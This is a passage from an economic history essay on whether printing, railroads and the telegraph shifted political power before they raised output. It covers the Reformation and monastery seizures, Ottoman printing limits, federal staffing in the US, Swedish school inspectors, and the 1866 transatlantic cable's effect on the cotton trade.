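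Competition among printers might simply reflect a lively city with many readers. To isolate the effect of competition, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers, which changed competition for reasons unrelated to a city's religion or prospects. Dittmar's *New Media, Competition and Growth*, which covers more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities, finds that a firm's output fell sharply when its owner died early. The relationships between competition, Protestant content and new laws remained in this test, which does not rely on distance from Mainz.

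### The dispute over distance

That independence matters because the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument is now disputed. Qiyi Charlotte Zhao's *Rethinking "Distance From"* (2023) objects to it on historical and statistical grounds. By 1480 printers had opened presses in more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries, so Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz could still have determined which cities had a press in 1500. Dittmar's paper partly answers this objection, since 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500 and the casting of type remained a trade secret for another forty years.

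Zhao's statistical objection is harder to answer. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other because they share rulers, trade and language, so anything that varies gradually across a map is likely to be correlated with distance from almost any point on it. She showed this with distance from Wittenberg, which other economists have used to predict which places became Protestant. When she replaced Wittenberg with 25 other locations, including an arbitrary point in the Black Forest, distance from 24 of them was a statistically significant predictor of Protestantism. Being close to Rome appeared to raise a city's chance of turning Protestant more than three times as much as being close to Wittenberg.

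She then simulated the problem. In each trial, an outcome at 1,000 random points depended only on distance from one centre, and she tested whether it also seemed to depend on distance from an unrelated centre. It did in 94% of trials at the 5% significance level, where a sound test would give about 5%. Her basic simulation produces false positives more readily than real data would, because the outcome follows distance exactly, with no random variation, so even a slight accidental correlation counts as significant. The Rome result, however, comes from the real cities of the Reformation.

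Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, similarly suspect that strong spatial trends have inflated the apparent certainty of results in the many studies that link modern outcomes to the distant past. Voth, in *Persistence*, replies that long-run effects are real and that some of the recent critiques are doubtful, though he agrees that researchers often misattribute effects or search until they find a significant one. His reply supports the wider field more than it supports the use of distance from Mainz.

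Distance may also have mattered for reasons unrelated to how fast news travelled. Davide Cantoni (2010) proposed that German lords found it safer to convert once powerful neighbours had done so, which would spread Protestantism outward from Saxony. Zhao objects that the half of Saxony next to the lands of Luther's protector was strongly Catholic in the 1520s, and that a neighbour's conversion could affect a territory's economy directly, which would invalidate the instrument. Other researchers have stopped using simple distance. A column that Naked Capitalism reposted as *Spreading Like Wildfire* (2020) explains much of the Reformation's spread by combining Luther's letters, visits and students with existing trade routes.

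Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, find another predictor of early presses. Towns that installed public mechanical clocks early also tended to adopt presses early, probably because both required similar technical skill. But a town with many skilled craftsmen might have prospered, or listened to reformers, without a press.

Dittmar's smaller estimate, about 20 points, holds up better in this dispute than the 78-point one, which deserves little weight, because it compares cities directly and doesn't use distance. Rubin's 29-point estimate does depend on distance from Mainz. The best independent support for a link between printing and Protestantism is the evidence from printers' deaths, but it concerns competition among printers and doesn't show how many cities would have stayed Catholic without a press.

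### From monasteries to palaces

A city could change its religion without changing who held power. In *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017) explain how religious change led to a change in power. In their account, rulers needed the Church's endorsement to be accepted as legitimate, and gave it land, tax exemptions and political influence in return. The Catholic Church could demand more while it was the only source of that endorsement. Protestant reformers would endorse a ruler for less because they needed princes to protect them. Their presence weakened the Catholic Church's position even with rulers who stayed Catholic.

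The first visible result was the closing of monasteries, which owned the largest share of the Church's income-producing land. Cantoni and colleagues collected records of 3,094 monasteries. The average number near a German town was steady before 1517. By 1600 it had fallen by more than two thirds in territories whose lords became Protestant, and by much less in Catholic territories.

Protestant theologians first proposed that monastic wealth should support pastors, schools and the poor, and in Luther's own territory much of the money did go to a common chest. Elsewhere the lords kept a growing share, and the theologians supplied legal arguments for it. Cantoni and colleagues find that lords enriched themselves substantially in 16 of 18 Protestant territories. In Hesse, the ruler took 40% of monastic wealth. His yearly income from monastery lands rose from 16,500 guilders in 1532 to 25,000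 in 1565, when it made up a seventh of state revenue. In the small lordship of Ruppin, the ruler's share of the land rose from 21% to 39% over the century.

University graduates moved from Church to secular work, as money did. Before the Reformation, about 57% of graduates took a first job in the Church. After 1520, that share fell by 11 to 13 percentage points more among graduates of Protestant universities than among graduates of Catholic ones. Theology dropped from roughly 10% of degrees at Protestant universities to below 2%. Administrative jobs, which had employed about a tenth of graduates, rose by a further 5 points at Protestant universities, though there are too few data to rule out chance. Some graduates were already moving to secular work before 1517, but at similar rates in both groups.

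Construction changed later. Between 1550 and 1599, an average Protestant territory started 1.5 more secular buildings per decade than a comparable Catholic one, against a pre-Reformation average of 2.2. Palaces and administrative buildings accounted for about half of the difference, and military buildings for none of it. The researchers attribute the delay to the lords' doubtful title to the land, which was disputed until the settlement that followed the 1546–47 war between the emperor and the Protestant princes.

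If competition between churches was the cause, Catholic rulers with Protestant neighbours should have gained as well. Cantoni and colleagues found that after 1550, Protestant territories did much more secular building than Catholic areas far from any Protestant border, but hardly more than Catholic areas near one. This fits their account, although neighbouring places might also build alike for other reasons.

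The transfer also raised state capacity. Lords now had more officials, more revenue and control over matters Church courts used to decide. Cantoni and colleagues leave open whether the lords used the wealth more productively. Taking a monastery's land moves its income to a new owner but does not by itself add to output. Their study also compares religions, not places with and without presses, so the link from printing to princely power still depends on Rubin's finding.

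### Why the Ottomans restricted printing

The Ottoman sultans also relied on religious authorities for legitimacy, and they protected them. The empire did not officially support printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, reject the explanation that the Ottomans distrusted new technology, since they adopted gunpowder weapons eagerly. They propose that a ruler asks what a technology will do to his own revenue, which they write as

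ruler's revenue = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

Here S₀ is the output that the ruler's revenue depends on, and β₀ is the share of it that he can collect. θ measures how productively people use the new technology, and equals 1 if they don't use it. γ is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy, and therefore on people's willingness to pay. If γ is positive, or only slightly negative, the ruler gains by allowing every use.

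Suppose free use of a technology would double output, so that θ can rise to 2. A ruler will then permit all uses if γ is above −0.5, some uses if γ is between −0.5 and −1, and no uses if γ is below −1. If γ is −1.2, for example, free use would double output but cut the ruler's revenue by 40%.

Firearms helped a sultan collect taxes and strengthened the army that supported him, whereas printing threatened the religious scholars whose endorsement made people more willing to pay. The Ottoman restriction applied to printing in Arabic script, and Jewish printers in Istanbul had been publishing in Hebrew since the fifteenth century, which is consistent with a concern about Muslim religious authority. European rulers had less reason to stop printers. Their bargain with the Church had begun to weaken more than a century before 1450, so by then they had other sources of legitimacy, and scribes in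 Paris delayed the press by only 20 years.

The model explains the contrast neatly, but the authors infer γ from what rulers did instead of measuring it. Other factors, such as the interests of groups with a stake in manuscripts, could also have contributed. The empire still had far fewer presses for its size in 1700, and Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* argues that the delay held back education and long-run development.

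The existing balance of power in each place determined how soon people could use the press, which reverses the usual question of how technology changes power. In western Europe, the Church had lost some of its hold over rulers before the press arrived, so the press probably accelerated a shift that also had other causes.

### When power shifted and when output rose

The shift in power from printing dates to the 1520s, when secular lords began to seize monasteries. Power passed from the Catholic Church, mainly to German princes. This was about 70 years after Gutenberg's first press, a delay almost as long as the 80 years that Crafts estimates for steam's effect on productivity. Once the Reformation began, resources moved quickly. The prince of Hesse was collecting monastery income within fifteen years of the Ninety-five Theses, and a general settlement followed in 1555.

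The gain date depends on the level of measurement:

| Level | Economic gain | When | Compared with the power shift of the 1520s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book trade | Real price of books down by two thirds | 1450–1500 | Earlier |
| City | Growth about 20 percentage points higher with a press | Between 1500 and 1600 | Order unknown |
| National economy | None found | No date | No gain to compare |

Printing raised productivity in its own industry before it shifted power. According to the LSE summary, book prices kept falling by 2.4% a year for more than a century, or by 1.7% after allowing for changes in the books themselves. The order is unclear for cities because their populations are known only for 1500 and 1600, so the extra growth could have begun in 1505 or in 1580. No one has found a gain from printing in national economies, but this is weak evidence that power shifted first. The best long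 series for the period covers England, which had only 3 of the 205 cities with early presses, so a gain was unlikely to show up there. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England had no productivity growth before 1600.

The struggle for power may also have reduced the economic gain. German cities with presses grew only about 4 percentage points more than other German cities in the sixteenth century, and by 1800 they had fallen behind. In the Netherlands, cities with presses grew more slowly than those without even before 1600. Dittmar points to the religious wars that printed propaganda helped provoke. Leiden lost a third of its people around the time of the Spanish siege of 1573–74, and the output of German presses fell by roughly 80% during the Thirty Years' War.

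Elsewhere the political change may have helped growth. About half of the Protestant cities in Germany passed laws establishing public schooling, and those cities later grew faster, according to research that Equitable Growth excerpts in *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*. Their institutions changed before at least part of the economic gain occurred.

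## Railroads

Historians can date the effects of railroads much more precisely than those of printing. The first major steam railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, when the British and American governments were already taking regular censuses. The American government also published a list of its employees every two years. Economists can use records like these to examine, county by county, whether the government's reach or the local economy grew first.

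The question is hard to answer for railroads because they could strengthen a government in two ways at once. They made districts richer, which gave the government more to tax, and they let inspectors from the capital arrive in days instead of weeks. Faster inspection is the direct effect on state capacity. A researcher who can't separate it from the growth in trade may mistake a growing economy for a stronger state.

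### Supervising officials from Washington

*Monitoring cost* is the effort it takes those at the centre to check whether distant agents follow orders. It was very high in the early United States. *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) describes customs collectors who undervalued imports to attract ships to their ports, because more ships brought them more fees. New York's collector from 1829 to 1838 took more than $1 million in bribes and embezzled funds. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect the customs houses, but visiting every office in a typical district and reporting to Washington took about 148 hours of unbroken travel, and 440 hours in the two remotest districts. The railroads of 1890 would have cut these times by about half.

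Department heads coped by hiring people they trusted, or people whom friends and party colleagues vouched for. Sociologists, following Max Weber, call such a state patrimonial, as opposed to a bureaucratic state, which recruits by merit and promotes by rule. Trust can substitute for inspection, but the supply of trusted people is limited, and a new administration wants to hire its own. When the presidency changed party in 1861, 72% of federal employees left, though the outbreak of the Civil War must account for some of the departures.

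If this account is right, faster travel should have let Washington open offices in places it couldn't previously supervise, and staff them with strangers. To test this, Mastrorocco and Teso digitized the federal staff lists from 1817 to 1905, which name 304,441 people, and located their workplaces. They counted a county as having a federal presence if at least one civilian federal employee worked there. They left out the Post Office because of its size, so village postmasters, probably the federal officials most Americans met, don't count.

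By this measure, the government only kept pace with the country's expansion for forty years, with staff in about 15% of counties in both 1817 and 1859. By 1905 it had staff in about 60% of counties, and the workforce on these lists had grown from 5,856 in 1859 to 79,835.

The estimate comes from comparing changes within counties:

presence = county effect + year effect + β × log(travel time to Washington) + controls

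The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once, such as the new taxes of the Civil War, and the county effect removes permanent differences between counties. Travel times come from maps of the railroads, rivers and canals in each decade. Mastrorocco and Teso assume that trains sped up from 13 miles an hour in 1830 to 37 in 1900, while stagecoaches stayed at 7.5. Compared with 1820, the average trip to Washington took about 16% less time by 1850, 45% less by 1860 and 70% less by 1900.

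Railroad promoters built where they expected growth, so fast travel and federal offices could have gone together without one causing the other. To address this, the regression controls for track inside the county, so that β reflects only track laid elsewhere along the route. It also controls for the county's *market access*, a measure of how cheaply it could trade with every other county, with more weight on populous ones.

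Two Ohio counties illustrate the remaining variation in travel time to Washington. Neither Adams nor Medina gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and their market access rose by almost the same amount. But travel time fell by 20% from Medina and 4% from Adams in the 1840s, then by 33% from Medina and 48% from Adams in the 1850s.

Adding the full set of controls moves β from −0.22 to −0.12, so nearly half of the raw relationship reflected local track and economic growth. With the controls, halving the travel time raises the chance of a federal presence by 0.12 × ln 2, or about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 13 points. The average county in the data had a 31% chance of a federal presence in any year.

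Mastrorocco and Teso also tested whether faster travel to Washington brought in federal offices by improving access to markets, including nearby Baltimore. If so, faster travel to bigger commercial cities should have had the same effect. Travel time to New York, Boston, Philadelphia, New Orleans, Chicago, San Francisco, St Louis and Cincinnati made no difference with the controls included. A later fall in travel time to Washington also did not predict a federal presence in the decade before it.

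If travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been 7.3 points lower in the 1860s, 11.5 points lower in the 1880s and 14.5 points lower after 1900. The last gap equals 404 counties, or roughly a third of the rise in the share after 1859. Growth also contributed, as a typical improvement in market access raised the chance of a federal presence a little under half as much as a typical improvement in travel time did.

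### Was it really supervision?

Mastrorocco and Teso compared which kinds of office spread to test whether faster travel helped Washington by improving supervision or in some other way, such as by letting headquarters answer local offices' questions sooner. Tax offices were especially hard to supervise, because nobody in Washington could see what a cargo or a barrel of whiskey was worth. Travel time also affected them most. Halving it raised the chance that a county had a tax office by about 18 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on offices of the War, Navy or Interior departments. Faster travel also brought more managers and clerks, whose work required judgement, but not more labourers or skilled tradesmen, whose output was easier to see.

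The most persuasive evidence is that, among counties that already had federal staff, those with faster travel were more likely to have a federal manager on site, even when the number of employees was the same. If railroads had only sped up advice, decisions should have moved towards headquarters instead.

Patronage also declined as travel times fell. Mastrorocco and Teso find that where travel time was one standard deviation longer, a typical gap between counties, the share of managers and clerks leaving within two years was 10 percentage points higher, against an average of 61%. The share of employees who had the same surname as a colleague in their office was also roughly double its usual level of about 4%. After the Civil War, when Washington had reason to distrust people from the former Confederacy, cutting travel time by one standard deviation raised the Southern-born share of staff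 by 14 percentage points. Travel time had made no difference to that share before 1861.

These staffing comparisons use only counties with a federal office, which were not randomly selected. Telegraph companies such as Western Union also strung wires along the tracks, so faster messages may explain some of the apparent effect of travel. Still, if railroads had only made places richer, it would be hard to explain why tax offices responded and Interior offices didn't.

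It is less clear who lost. Counties that gained federal staff tended to have more state and local employees as well, so the federal government wasn't displacing state and local governments. The most likely losers were importers and distillers who had paid less than they owed, and local patrons who had filled offices with relatives.

### School inspectors in Sweden

In Sweden it is easier to identify who lost power. An ordinance of 1842 required every parish to provide a school, but let it temporarily use an ambulatory school, which moved from place to place. The government wanted permanent schools that taught geography and history as well as the Lutheran catechism. Many local taxpayers wanted something cheaper, and many priests thought the catechism and biblical history were enough. In 1861 parliament decided to appoint national inspectors. They could not yet force a parish to do anything,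 but they could embarrass it in their annual reports to the ministry. One inspector spent 262 days of 1862 away from home, often travelling by horse-drawn carriage on bad roads.

By 1868 railways connected Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö, but much of the country still had no line. That year the national statistical office recorded how children were taught in each deanery, a group of parishes. In the 170 deaneries outside the three big cities, on average 35% of children attended permanent public schools. The share was about 17 percentage points higher where both the deanery and the inspector's home district had a station.

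This comparison is useful because a school inspector needed a station at both ends of the journey, whereas a railway brings trade and new ideas to any district with a station, wherever the inspector lives. Deaneries that had a station when their inspector did not did little better than deaneries with no railway. A connection also mattered less where the inspector lived within 30 kilometres, close enough to ride out and back in a day without a train. Districts on lines that the state had planned but not yet built looked no different from others.

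Peter Wingren, an inspector in Lund, had six deaneries to cover. Three were within 30 kilometres and two of the others had stations. The sixth, Södra Åsbo, was 44 kilometres away and had none, so it must have been the hardest to visit.

The relationship with permanent schools remains after allowing for regional income, towns, rugged terrain and the old postal routes, a rough guide to how well the state had reached an area before the trains. Children in connected deaneries were more likely to study geography and history, but in the strictest comparison this difference could easily have arisen by chance.

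All of this evidence comes from 1868, the only year for which such detailed figures were collected, so it is impossible to check whether the connected deaneries already had more permanent schools before the railway, or how long their lead lasted. There were also only 36 inspectors, and an energetic one with a station nearby would have raised the figures for every district he visited. Railway staff didn't always take the state's side. The son of one station master remembered that his father used to telephone the schools as soon as the inspector had left the station.

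### Railways and separatist movements

In much of Europe, unlike in Sweden, railways reached peoples who wanted to leave the state that was building them. Pengl, Muller-Crepon and colleagues (2025), in *The train wrecks of modernization*, combined maps of ethnic settlement with the dates of railway construction across Europe, excluding the British Isles. They followed each minority region from 1816 to 1945 and recorded when a separatist organization first demanded autonomy or independence, when a secessionist war began and when the region broke away.

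In an average year, about 1.1% of the regions had such an event. A region's first railway raised the yearly risk by about 1.5 percentage points. The increase began at once and faded only after about fifty years.

Governments sometimes built lines because they expected trouble, which would make railways look more dangerous than they were. In 1863, for example, Russia used its new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw to send troops against a Polish revolt. Pengl and colleagues therefore simulated the network each state would have built if it had used the same mileage only to connect as many people as possible. When they used the simulated lines to predict where real ones went, the estimated effect was larger. The regions' histories before their first railway weren't perfectly parallel, but the gaps were small.

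The explanation seems to lie in which places a line connected. Good connections between a region and the capital let in police, teachers and officials, and a typical improvement reduced separatism by 0.8 points a year. Good connections within the region helped its inhabitants organize and raised the risk by 0.3 points. These figures require stronger assumptions than the main result because they don't come from simply comparing regions before and after their first line. They agree with the American evidence, which also concerns travel to the capital. Better access to the country's large cities, which might have given people an economic reason to stay, had no clear separate effect.

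The effect of railways on separatism was strongest in large minority regions and in poor states with weak administrations, mainly the Russian and Ottoman empires and their successors. It mostly took the form of new demands and wars. The effect on successful secession was small and, in some versions of the test, indistinguishable from zero. Building a line into a restive province did not reliably benefit the state. Railways gave many minorities an organizational advantage, but only a few turned it into institutional power.

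### The managerial firm

Like the Treasury in Washington, railroad companies had to manage staff scattered over hundreds of miles, and on a railroad a mistake could kill people. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the business historian Alfred Chandler traced the modern managerial firm to the way railroads solved this problem. Before the 1840s, owners ran nearly all American businesses themselves and could see most of what went on. Railroads mostly had a single track, which trains travelling in opposite directions had to share. After a head-on collision in 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts divided its line into sections, put a manager in charge of each, and spelled out who reported to whom. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum, superintendent of the New York and Erie, required regular reports from his staff so that he could compare divisions.

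According to Chandler, these salaried managers took over work that markets and small traders had done, and did it more cheaply when traffic was heavy. Manufacturers and retailers later built similar hierarchies. On the railroads, this large organizational advantage soon came with power over customers. A farm town with one line had to pay what the company asked, while shippers in a city with several lines could bargain. Companies sometimes charged more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same track.

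Railroads also set rules for people who were not their customers. Most towns set their clocks by the sun, and the railroads together used about fifty different times. On 18 November 1883, railroads in the United States and Canada switched to time zones an hour apart. Most cities soon reset their clocks to match, though Congress did not make the zones law until 1918.

Farmers and merchants had turned to their state governments well before that. Several Midwestern legislatures limited railroad rates in the early 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld these limits in 1877. But in 1886 the Court ruled that states could not regulate rates for interstate journeys, much as it would later rule on electricity. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887, which required reasonable rates, banned secret discounts for favoured shippers, and prohibited pools, in which competing railroads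 shared traffic or revenue. The act also restricted charging more for shorter trips than for longer ones and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints. The commission had to go to court to enforce its orders, and it could do little about rates after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1897. It gained the power to set maximum rates in 1906.

Historians disagree about how much regulation constrained the companies. In *Escaping the Periphery*, Maggor (2024) notes that business historians, including Chandler, have generally assumed that American railroads were unregulated or that the regulation didn't work. Maggor argues that it worked rather well as a kind of industrial policy. By controlling the prices of the country's largest corporations, governments helped manufacturers grow on the western frontier. In Argentina and India, by contrast, railways made it cheaper to export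 raw materials and import manufactured goods, which deepened those countries' dependence on raw material exports.

On both views, the companies gained power early. Legislators would probably not have fought over rates in the 1870s if the railroads had been ordinary businesses. It is therefore reasonable to date the American companies' power to about 1870, with some of it passing back to government between 1887 and 1906.

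### Measuring the economic gain

The gain in output from railroads is harder to date than the shift in power, because economists' estimates of its size differ by a factor of ten. Robert Fogel reported his first results in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), which begins by asking whether historians may legitimately consider alternatives to what happened. He thought they had to, since saying that railroads made the United States rich implies a claim about a United States without them. The economic historian Lance Davis remembers the book that followed in 1964 as a major milestone for quantitative history.

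Fogel measured the social saving of railroads, the extra cost of moving the same goods without them. For farm products in 1890, he estimated it at 2.7% of national output if they had gone by water and wagon instead, which was less than a year's growth at the time. Much of the loss came from farmland too far from any waterway, which he assumed people would abandon. Fogel regarded such a figure as an upper limit, because people without railroads would have shipped less and dug more canals.

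In earlier work with Dave Donaldson, Richard Hornbeck measured how much farmland rose in value as the railroad network expanded between 1870 and 1890 and gave counties better market access. They estimated that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60% and caused an economic loss equal to 3.2% of national output. A previous estimate of the loss, made with a different method, was almost the same.

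The much larger estimate comes from factory data. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used the census of manufactures to compare factories' sales in each county with their spending on materials, labour and capital. On average, factories spent only about 80 cents per dollar of sales. Under perfect competition that gap would disappear, because firms would keep expanding until the last dollar they spent brought in just one dollar. A gap this large suggests that something, such as scarce credit or established firms' pricing power, was keeping factories too small.

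In that situation a railroad can raise output simply by encouraging factories to expand. Suppose a county's factories sell $100,000 of goods a year and spend $80,000 making them. A new line elsewhere in the network brings more customers within reach, and the factories grow by a fifth, to sales of $120,000 and costs of $96,000. The surplus rises from $20,000 to $24,000, although no factory has become more efficient. Fogel's method would record only the saving on freight. These proportions are close to the real ones. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that a typical difference between counties in the market access they gained from 1860 to 1880 raised a county's sales, costs and surplus by about 20% each.

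"Growth Off the Rails" uses a model of trade between all U.S. counties to estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railroads, even with the same population. Adding Fogel's 2.7% brings the total loss to about 8%, three times his figure. If the country had also attracted fewer people, few enough that workers were as well off as they actually were in 1890, the loss would have been 27%. Extra canals would have offset only a small part of the loss.

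The 27% mostly describes the size of the American economy. People who stayed in Europe would have produced something there, so the world would have lost much less. Both estimates depend on treating the 20-cent gap as a sign that factories were too small. Any cost the calculation missed, such as an owner's working hours or wear on machinery, would widen the gap even if there were no inefficiency. The 8% seems the better guide to what railroads added, though it could still be too high. Fogel's figure is probably too low, because it is an upper limit only if the rest of the economy was working efficiently.

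### Why British gains came quickly

All of these American estimates are for 1890, or for changes after 1860, so they can't show when the gain began. The British figures can. Crafts applied growth accounting, the method he used for mill and mine engines, to railways as well:

| Period | From more railway capital per worker | From more productive railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
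| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The figures are percentage points a year added to the growth of output per worker. In the first period, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year and railway profits were 0.6% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.14. The contributions add up to about 8% by 1870.

That is much more than Fogel's 2.7%, partly because the methods differ. As with steam engines, growth accounting leaves out what else investors might have done with their money, while Fogel's method measures the saving over the next best way of moving the goods. Britain already had a good canal network, and Crafts accepts earlier findings that railways had little effect on where industry settled. A British social saving calculated by Fogel's method might therefore be well below 8%.

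The speed of the gain is more certain than its size. Railways were adding to productivity within twenty years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line, compared with a lag of about eighty years for steam as a whole and forty for electricity. Investors built the network quickly, with the main trunk routes and about 7,000 miles of track in place by the early 1850s, and by 1855 the capital in railways equalled 30% of GDP. Mill owners could also use railways without rebuilding their mills, whereas the benefits of electric motors came only with new factories. Engineers in 1830 had sixty years of experience since Watt's patent to draw on. Measured from that patent, the lag for railways would be nearly as long as the lag for steam as a whole.

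Most of the early gain came from the quantity of capital. Only 0.02 of the 0.16 points between 1830 and 1850 came from railways using their inputs more efficiently. The British gain in labour productivity therefore dates to between 1830 and 1850, but the gain from the railways' own efficiency became substantial only between 1850 and 1870.

The timing in the United States was probably similar. The economic historian Albert Fishlow estimated in 1965 that railroads were already saving about 4% of national output in 1859. His figure is larger than Fogel's for 1890 mainly because it includes passengers and other freight as well as farm products.

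### Which came first

In the United States, railroads brought economic gains before the federal government's power grew. In 1859 they were already saving the country a good deal on transport, but the share of counties with federal staff was no higher than in 1817. Federal offices spread in the 1860s, one decade, perhaps two, after the first measurable gain. Economic growth caused part of this spread, because richer counties attracted tax offices.

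Within individual counties, the order is less clear because factories grew and federal offices opened in the same decades, and a census taken every ten years can't show which came first. Mastrorocco and Teso also find that faster travel to Washington was associated with bigger factories and more urban counties. Better government may have helped the local economy, in which case some of the growth came after the shift in power.

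Sweden provides the strongest evidence that railroads shifted power before they raised output. The state began building its main lines in 1856, and by 1868 inspectors who could travel by train seem to have been getting distant parishes to comply. The network was still too small to raise national output much. But the inspectors' influence is inferred from a single year and concerns only one policy. In the Russian and Ottoman empires, separatists began organizing soon after the first track arrived, though few of them won power.

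Railroad companies gained an advantage and lowered the cost of transport as soon as trains ran, partly because of their new managers. Their institutional power came later. The companies' power over towns and shippers was plain by about 1870, a decade or more after the saving that Fishlow measured, but it did not bring them most of the gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the $8 billion invested in American railroads by 1890 returned 48% a year to society, or about $3.8 billion. The companies kept 7% of that, little more than 3% a year on the investment.

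Britain's railway companies kept their position after their productivity growth had slowed. Using better data than Crafts's earlier work, Crafts, Mills and Mulatu (2007), in *Total factor productivity growth on Britain's railways, 1852-1912*, found that railway productivity growth fell between 1850 and 1870 and then settled at about 1.1% a year. Some companies did far worse than others, with much higher costs than necessary. Crafts and colleagues blame managers whom shareholders failed to control, in an industry where companies colluded and which was very hard to enter.

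## The telegraph

An electric telegraph sends pulses of current down a wire, and an operator at the far end turns them back into letters. Samuel Morse opened the first American line, about 40 miles long, between Washington and Baltimore in May 1844. Before the telegraph, news travelled no faster than the horse, ship or train that carried it, apart from short messages relayed between signal towers. Merchants gained from the telegraph almost at once, and one of their gains can be dated to the day. These early gains are evidence against power shifting before output, which might have been expected because governments and armies wanted fast news at least as much as merchants did.

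### Cotton prices and the Atlantic cable

In 1865 a merchant who bought cotton in New York had to guess what it would fetch in Liverpool. The latest Liverpool prices usually took about ten days to reach him by steamship, and his cotton then had to cross the Atlantic, so it arrived some three weeks after those prices were quoted. Demand could change a lot in that time, because Lancashire's mills sold much of their yarn and cloth abroad, mainly on the Continent, and their orders rose and fell with wars and peace negotiations.

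On 28 July 1866 a telegraph cable under the Atlantic cut the communication delay to about one day. It was the fifth attempt in almost ten years. The first cable had snapped in 1857, another had worked for three weeks in 1858 but too slowly for business, and by 1866 few people expected success. The completion date depended on weather and luck, so merchants could not have arranged their trade around it. Comparing the months before and after is therefore unusually informative.

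Steinwender's *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) compares the cotton trade in the year before and the year after the transatlantic cable, a total of 604 working days. Cotton accounted for more than half of American exports in the mid-nineteenth century. She collected daily prices for the same grade of cotton from the New York Times and the Liverpool Mercury, along with shipments, freight charges and the age of the latest foreign news. The average gap between the two cities' prices fell 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound. Its variance, a measure of how much the gap swung from day to day, fell 93%. Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool rose from 460 bales to 632.

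Steinwender's data begin only three months after the American Civil War ended, and cotton was getting cheaper in both cities. As a share of the New York price, the average price gap fell only from 16% to 14%. Steinwender points out that merchants paid most transport costs by weight, so the gap in pence is the better measure, and she finds the same drop after subtracting those costs. The fall in variance is more convincing because it doesn't rest only on comparing two years. The age of the news also varied within each period, because weather made some crossings faster than others before the cable, and the line sometimes failed for a few days after it. Each extra day of delay raised the variance of the price gap by about 23%.

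To turn price gaps into a loss, she compares what merchants shipped with what they would have shipped had they known the price on arrival. When they guessed wrong, too little cotton reached Liverpool in weeks when the mills wanted it badly and too much in slack weeks. The loss on each day's shipments is at least

(Liverpool price on arrival − New York price at purchase − transport cost)² ÷ 2(*d* + *s*)

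where *d* is how far the Liverpool price falls for each extra thousand bales and *s* is how far the New York price rises. Her estimates put *d* + *s* at about 1.9 pence a pound. A bale weighs about 400 pounds, so an unexplained gap of 1 penny costs about £440 a day. A gap of 4 pence costs sixteen times as much, about £7,100, because the formula squares the gap. This is why the swings mattered more than the average, and they account for about three quarters of the gain.

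Over a year, the loss fell from about £838,000 to £109,000. The difference is about 8% of the value of the cotton exported, with a margin of error from 4% to 13%. If the other American cotton ports gained as much as New York and no other export gained anything, it comes to 3% of all American exports. Supposing that exports were about 6% of national output, a typical share for the period, the calculation is:

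Gain as a share of output: 0.03 × 0.06 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

Even a good statistical office would have struggled to find this gain in GDP, because it was a one-time increase of 0.2% in an economy still recovering from a civil war. Part of it also went to British mill owners, so it was not part of American output. The gain was still substantial by the standards of earlier technologies, equal to about nine years of steam's contribution to British growth between 1800 and 1830.

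The estimate is probably too low for the longer run. It leaves out trading in cotton futures, which the cable made possible and which developed from about 1868. It also leaves out the saving from holding less cotton in Liverpool, where stocks roughly halved in the five years after the cable. These changes took time because merchants had to invent new ways of doing business. The first gain needed no reorganization because merchants already met at the cotton exchange, whose newsroom gave them the latest telegrams free, so they could act on a Liverpool price the day it arrived. By contrast, a factory owner who bought an electric motor might have had to wait for a new building to benefit from it.

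Markets within the United States had moved together even earlier. According to the economic historian Nonnenmacher, wheat and corn prices in Buffalo lagged four days behind New York's in 1846, and the lag disappeared when a telegraph line joined the cities in 1848. But he warns that such evidence can exaggerate the benefit. A trader who is first to learn the New York price can profit at someone else's expense, and once every trader knows it, none may be better off. The Buffalo prices alone don't resolve this concern. Steinwender's evidence does so for cotton, because it shows that merchants shipped different quantities when they had fresher news.

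The effect also appeared on longer routes. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) cite an estimate that the cable laid between Britain and India in 1870 explains about a quarter of the fall in price gaps between the two countries from 1815 to 1913. By that estimate, cheaper shipping and other causes explain the rest.

### Rice and credit in China

China's Qing government began building a domestic telegraph network in the 1880s, mainly to defend itself against foreign invasion. *Wiring China* (Hao, Li and Nye, 2021) compares monthly rice prices in pairs of prefectures, which are districts roughly equivalent to large counties. Once the telegraph reached a pair, the difference between their prices shrank by 6.6 percentage points, about a sixth of its average level. Few other new technologies can account for this change in the interior, since railways did not appear until 1895 and steamships kept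 to the coast and the Yangzi.

The data cover 114 prefectures in nine southern provinces over 504 months. The telegraph helped most where neither prefecture could use waterways and the ground was rugged, which had made couriers slow and expensive. If the lines had merely reached places whose trade was already growing, one would expect the largest gains along the rivers, where trade was easiest.

The telegraph also brought credit markets closer together. *Telegraph and capital market integration* (Hao and Wang, 2025) finds that a telegraph connection reduced the difference in interest rates between two prefectures by 1.27 percentage points. Traditional banks helped narrow this gap only where the same bank had branches in both prefectures, apparently because banks shared information internally but not with competitors.

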